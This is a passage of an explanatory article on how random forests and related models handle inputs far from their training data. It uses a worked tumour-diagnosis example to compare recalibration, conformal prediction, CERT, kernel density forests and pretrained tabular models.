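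Ecologists have a similar problem when they train a forest on field plots and use it to map a whole continent, including mountains or deserts where nobody took samples. In 2021, Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed marking the part of such a map where the model has suitable training data, which they call the area of applicability. They first standardise each feature and multiply it by its importance in the model. They then calculate a dissimilarity index:

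DI = distance to the nearest training case / average distance between training cases

The threshold is the highest index value among the training cases after outliers are removed. Each training case's index is calculated using only cases from other cross-validation folds. Locations with an index above the threshold fall outside the area of applicability. In the simulations, the cross-validation error was a good guide to the real error inside the area but not outside it.

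If the standard deviations are 80 for the marker and 15 years for age, and both features have equal importance, the training patient nearest to A is at least (100,000 − 400)/80 = 1,245 standard deviations away. If training patients are on average 1.8 standard deviations apart, A's index is about 690, whereas an ordinary patient's would usually be well below 1.

Distances are less reliable for detecting a single odd combination among many features. Suppose a typical new patient is 4.5 standard deviations from the nearest training case across 25 features. If the weight of 4 kg adds a gap of 1.8 standard deviations in one feature, the total rises only to √(4.5² + 1.8²), or about 4.8. Multiplying each feature's gap by its importance makes the weight gap larger if the forest relies on weight, but it also shrinks gaps in features that the forest ignores, which brings back the problem of the canary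 feature.

### How often an alarm is right

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. In the tests by Devos and colleagues, half the records were altered. Suppose instead that only one hospital record in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of ordinary records. Among 100,000 records, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct, and doctors would soon learn to ignore them. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alarms to almost half, if the detector could still catch 95% of unfamiliar records.

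The hospital can make false alarms less disruptive by matching the response to the check. A reading outside the training range justifies asking the laboratory to confirm it, which takes a few minutes. An unusual list of leaves is harder to interpret and might justify only a note asking the doctor to look at the record before the probability appears. Running both checks covers extreme values and many strange combinations, but it also produces more false alarms than running either one alone.

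None of these scores can detect a change that leaves the inputs looking ordinary, such as when a second hospital admits milder cases. That hospital can find the problem only by comparing predictions with outcomes for some of its own patients.

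## Can the probability itself be corrected?

A correction can lower the probability for input A, the 75-year-old with a marker reading of 100,000, only if it uses information that distinguishes A from a 75-year-old with a reading of 150. The usual corrections use only the forest's output, which is 0.96 for both patients. Methods that model where the training data lie can distinguish the two, and most of them move A's probability towards the share of malignant cases in the training data. This removes the unsupported confidence, but it can also discard information that was still valid.

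### Recalibrating the score

Recalibration fits a function that converts a model's scores into better probabilities, using cases that the model was not trained on. Platt scaling fits a sigmoid to the score s:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·s)))

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can correct more complicated errors but needs more data. Both methods compute the new probability from the score alone, so two patients with a score of 0.96 will still have the same probability after correction.

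Recalibration can even make the prediction for A more extreme. Suppose the hospital collects data on 200 new patients who follow the same pattern as the training data. All 90 patients with a score of 0.96 have malignant tumours, and so do all ten with a score of 0.64. Isotonic regression converts both scores to 1.00. This improves the predictions for these patients, because the ten-tree forest was underconfident about them. But it also raises A's score from 0.96 to 1.00, and that of input B, the 25-year-old with the same impossible reading, from 0.64 to 1.00.

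The forest would still count as calibrated, because calibration only has to hold on average across inputs with the same predicted probability. Recalibration may help little even for ordinary patients, since Shaker and Hüllermeier found that well-tuned forests already matched the leading recalibration methods.

An analyst could let the fitted function depend on a second quantity, such as the distance to the nearest training case. This would help with moderately unusual patients if the calibration data include enough of them with known outcomes. The data include no outcomes for patients with a reading of 100,000, so the function cannot be fitted to cases like that.

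### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single probability with a set of classes that contains the true class at a chosen rate, such as 95%. According to *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (Dewolf, 2024), the method needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, and its guarantee holds for finite samples.

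A common version of conformal prediction gives each calibration case a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to its true class. With n calibration cases and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. The set for a new input includes every class whose score is at or below the threshold. The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as when all are drawn at random from one source.

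With the same 200 new patients, 180 scores are 0.04 and 20 are 0.36. For a rate of 95%, the threshold is the 191st smallest score, which is 0.36. For input A, "malignant" scores 0.04 and "benign" scores 0.96, so the set contains only "malignant". For B, the scores are 0.36 and 0.64, which gives the same set. The 95% rate is guaranteed only on average over patients like those in the calibration data, and neither A nor B is such a patient, so a doctor would be wrong to read either set as 95% certain.

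Dewolf distinguishes this average guarantee from a conditional one, which holds within specific subsets of the data. Calibrating each group separately can provide a conditional guarantee, but small groups are a problem. For eleven patients over 90, the required rank at 95% is 12 × 0.95, rounded up to 12, but there are only eleven scores, so the method has to include both classes. A group needs at least 19 patients before the method can exclude either class. Dewolf also studies clustering the data as a compromise between conditional guarantees and using as much of the data as possible.

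A set with both classes would be a sensible answer for A. An analyst could obtain it by treating "readings above the training maximum" as a separate group, because that group has no calibration cases. But the range check that defines the group would already identify A as atypical, and conformal prediction would only express that result as a set.

### Larger leaves and smoothed counts

Other remedies change the forest. Larger leaves give less extreme probabilities when they include cases of the other class, and in simulations by Barreñada and colleagues, a larger minimum node size raised the calibration slope. Larger leaves do not help with A, though, because each leaf in the ten-tree forest already holds 100 patients, half the training data, and the outermost leaves still extend without limit.

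The Laplace correction adds one imaginary case of each class to every leaf, so a tree's output depends on how many cases the leaf contains. Without the correction, the ten-tree forest would still output 0.96 for A if it had learned from only 20 patients with the same proportions. With it, the marker trees would output 11/12 and the age trees 10/12, for an average of 0.88. With 200 patients, the corrected average is 0.95. The correction sensibly makes a larger change when leaves contain fewer cases, but it makes the same change for the 75-year-old with a reading of 150 as for any other patient who reaches the same leaves.

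### Adding background points

A tree could recognise an empty region if the training data included points there. Giles Hooker proposed this in 2004 with Confidence and Extrapolation Representation Trees (CERT), and Munson and Kegelmeyer extended the idea to forests. All the training cases form one class, whatever their original labels, and background points spread evenly over the feature space form the other. The trees learn to separate the two, and the probability of "background" estimates the extrapolation risk:

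Extrap(x) = f_U(x) / (f_U(x) + f_D(x))

f_U is the uniform density of the background and f_D is the density of the training data. The risk is near 0 where training cases are dense, 0.5 where the densities are equal and 1 where there are no training cases.

With many features, a random sample of background points would be too sparse to give stable results, so the algorithm calculates the expected number of points in each region instead of drawing any. Suppose 200 expected background points are spread evenly over marker readings from 0 to 200,000. The interval from 0 to 400 contains 0.4 of them and all 200 patients, so its risk is 0.4/200.4, or 0.002. The interval above 400 contains the remaining 199.6 points and no patients, so the risk for A is 1.

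The result depends on how far the background extends. If it stopped at 400, the trees would gain nothing from a split there, and A would get the same risk as a genuine reading just below 400.

Munson and Kegelmeyer tested CERT on artificial data for which they could calculate the true risk. They drew points from mixtures of one to four two-dimensional normal distributions, with 250 points from each and ten random mixtures of each size. They then compared a single CERT tree with a forest of 100 at points across a grid. These are the root mean squared errors, averaged over the ten mixtures:

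| Distributions in the mixture | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.174 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.121 |
| 3 | 0.172 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.152 | 0.098 |

The forest had the lower error in all 40 mixtures, but its trees needed pruning, which removes splits that mainly fit noise. In an example with 750 points, the average error was 0.095 with pruned trees and 0.207 with unpruned ones. Default forest settings, which grow trees until their leaves are pure, would therefore be a poor choice for this task.

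CERT can also rate a region as safe before splitting off its empty parts. With 25 features, halving the range of ten of them reduces 200 expected background points to about 0.2. If the remaining region contains 50 patients, its risk is 0.2/50.2, or 0.004, so splitting further gains little, even if most of the region is empty. Irrelevant features caused less trouble. When Munson and Kegelmeyer added nine features of uniform noise to the newspaper data, the CERT forest gave them little weight.

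Munson and Kegelmeyer report the risk separately from the forest's probability and use it to flag predictions. An analyst could also use it to correct the probability, by taking a weighted average of the forest's output and the class base rate (the share of each class in the training data). If the base rate is weighted by the risk, A's probability falls from 0.96 to 0.50, while an ordinary patient's probability, with a risk of 0.002, barely changes.

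### Kernel density forests

A kernel density forest builds a similar average into the model. Dey and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and later revised the method and published it under a new title, *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (Dey, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

The method starts with an ordinary forest and groups training cases into the same region if they share a leaf in every tree, which gives the ten-tree forest four regions. It then fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped density, to the cases in each region. Cases from other regions also contribute, weighted by how often they share leaves with that region's cases. The original version added up the Gaussians of all regions, while the later version uses only the Gaussian nearest to the input and reduces the influence of cases from other regions as the training set grows.

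This gives a density f_k(x) for each class k. The method then adds a small constant δ to every density and applies Bayes' rule, with P_k as the base rate of class k:

p(k | x) = (f_k(x) + δ) P_k / Σ_i (f_i(x) + δ) P_i

The base rates add up to 1, so the denominator equals F + δ, where F is the sum of f_i(x) P_i over the classes. The formula is therefore a weighted average:

p(k | x) = [F / (F + δ)] × q_k + [δ / (F + δ)] × P_k

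Here q_k = f_k(x) P_k / F is the probability without the constant. Near the training data, F is much larger than δ and the result is close to q_k. Far away, the Gaussian falls towards zero, so δ is much larger than F and the result approaches the base rate. The weight of the base rate has the same form as the CERT risk, with δ in place of the uniform density. Dey and colleagues prove that the output converges to the base rates as the distance from the training data grows, if the Gaussians' widths are bounded and not zero.

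The original method sets δ to the lowest density found at any training case, divided by the number of cases and a further constant C. Suppose the 90 older patients with high markers have a mean reading of 160 and a standard deviation of 60, and the patient with a reading of 400 has the lowest density in the training data. With C = 1, and ignoring age and the small contributions of other regions, the probability of malignancy for a 75-year-old is as follows:

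| Marker reading | Ten-tree forest | Kernel density forest |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| 460 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 100,000 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The correction works for A, but it also removes almost all the confidence at a reading of 500, which is only a quarter above the training maximum. A doctor might have good reason to expect the trend to continue that far. Making δ smaller does little to delay the drop in confidence, because a Gaussian falls steeply. Dividing δ by 1,000 would move the reading at which the probability is 0.75 from about 460 to only about 535.

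### Gains far from the data and losses near it

Dey and colleagues tested the later method on 45 public tables. They scaled each table so that the training case farthest from the origin was at distance 1, then created test inputs in random directions at distances from 1 to 5. They measured the average gap between the model's confidence and the largest base rate. The gap was much smaller for kernel density forests than for ordinary forests. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling failed completely, as expected, because they use only the model's score.

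The measure favours kernel density forests because it treats the base rate as the correct answer, and these forests return to the base rate by construction. The created inputs also have no true classes. The experiment confirms that predictions return to the base rate at realistic distances in real tables, but it does not show that the base rate is a better prediction there than the random forest's.

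On test cases from the same source as the training data, the later method was about as accurate as the original forests or more accurate. Its calibration was better than theirs and similar to that of isotonic regression and Platt scaling. In the 2022 results on simulated data with few features, the original models were at least as accurate and well calibrated as the density versions when there was plenty of training data, and the density versions did better only when there was little.

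On three sets of images, the neural-network version of the later method was 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the original networks. But when a network trained on everyday objects received pictures of house numbers, the method reduced the gap between the network's confidence and the base rate from 0.87 to 0.01. With isotonic regression, the gap was still 0.85.

The evidence for tables is limited because Dey and colleagues excluded those with categorical features or missing values, and hospital records usually have both. The proof also doesn't establish how far an input must be from the data before confidence falls, and they argue that no guarantee of such a distance could hold for every training distribution.

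### Pretrained tabular models

Another option is to replace the forest with a pretrained tabular model, such as TabPFN or TabICL. These neural networks learn to predict one column from the others by training on millions of synthetic tables. At the hospital, the model would receive the training patients and a new patient together and return a probability without further training.

In Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, a simplified model of such predictions gives the same retreat as a kernel density forest:

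p(y | x) = (α π_y + Σ_i β(d_i) [y_i = y]) / (α + Σ_i β(d_i))

π_y is a prior probability for class y, α is its strength and β(d_i) is a weight that shrinks to zero as training row i gets farther from x. The bracket is 1 if row i belongs to class y and 0 otherwise. Far from the data the sums vanish and the output returns to the prior.

Real pretrained models follow this pattern only sometimes. Wu and colleagues tested three of them on rows from new entities, such as a person or seller absent from the training rows. Among rows of known classes, average confidence was about 5 percentage points lower for new entities than for familiar ones. On a table of fetal heart recordings, TabPFN's confidence also fell more steeply with distance from the training rows than tree models' confidence did. But on three other tables, about consumers, forest cover and dementia, confidence was higher for rows far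 from the training data.

Lower confidence was not always useful either. On a table of gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for familiar entities and 0.51 for new entities with known gestures. It was 0.76 for gestures of a class missing from the training rows, where every prediction must be wrong.

Wu and colleagues also measured how often each model gives a row of a missing class lower confidence than a row of a known class. When the known rows came from new entities instead of familiar ones, this rate fell by 8.5 to 9.2 points for the pretrained models. It fell by 5.1 points for CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, and by 2.1 for TabM, a neural network trained on each table. Replacing trees with a pretrained model could therefore make confidence a less reliable sign of a missing class. Their remedy produces a detection score but doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

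In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied whether a change in the data harms a pretrained model's accuracy. These models learn from synthetic tables in which the known rows and the rows to predict come from the same source, so they aren't trained on changes of source. Across 14 datasets, the effect of a change on accuracy ranged from a gain of 9.4 percentage points on income data to a loss of 83.5 points on forest cover data. An alarm based on confidence went off every time in both cases, although only the forest cover change reduced accuracy.

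Nguyen and colleagues' method, CALD, briefly adjusts the last part of the model to change its predictions for a new batch while keeping it accurate on a few labelled cases. CALD raises an alarm if this is unusually easy. With the better of two pretrained models on each dataset, it flagged at least 99% of batches on six of the seven datasets with harmful changes, and 71% on the seventh, which concerned heart disease. It correctly raised no alarm at least 92% of the time on four of the seven datasets with harmless changes, but it almost always gave a false alarm on bank marketing data. These rates may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose one setting using data they knew had changed.

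CALD would not help with a single patient because it needs a batch of rows, 128 in these experiments. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude engineering errors, which would include a laboratory system misplacing a decimal point. They tested a version of TabPFN trained on synthetic data that change over time, but every harmful change remained harmful. They compared alarms for pretrained models, so their results do not show whether a forest would have lost less accuracy.

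### The cost of returning to the base rate

A base rate can itself be a confident prediction. In the tumour data it is 0.50, but if only 4% of patients return to hospital within a month, the base rate predicts "no readmission" with a confidence of 0.96. A kernel density forest would assign that confidence to an impossible patient. Even a probability of 0.50 is ambiguous, because it could mean that similar patients had mixed outcomes or that there were no similar patients. The doctor would need a separate warning to know which.

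Returning to the base rate also ignores every feature, including those that are perfectly ordinary. A's reading is probably an error, but A's age is still informative. Suppose again that nine in ten such readings are typing errors and that every patient with a genuine reading this high has a malignant tumour. One alternative is to treat the reading as missing and average only the four age trees:

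| | A, aged 75 | B, aged 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under these assumptions | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Ten-tree forest | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Age trees alone | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The base rate is a slightly better prediction than the forest's for B, but a much worse one for A. Ignoring only the suspicious reading gives a good estimate for both, but a check must first identify the faulty feature. This is easy when one value is far out of range. For the patient who weighs 4 kg and is 180 cm tall, however, either number could be wrong, and leaving out the weight may give a different prediction from leaving out the height.

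The ranking also depends on how often extreme readings are genuine. If half of them were, B's risk would be 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.55. The base rate would then be the closest of the three predictions, and the prediction from the age trees alone would be far too low. The laboratory cannot estimate the proportion of genuine readings from the training data, but it could do so by repeating the test whenever a reading is above the training maximum.
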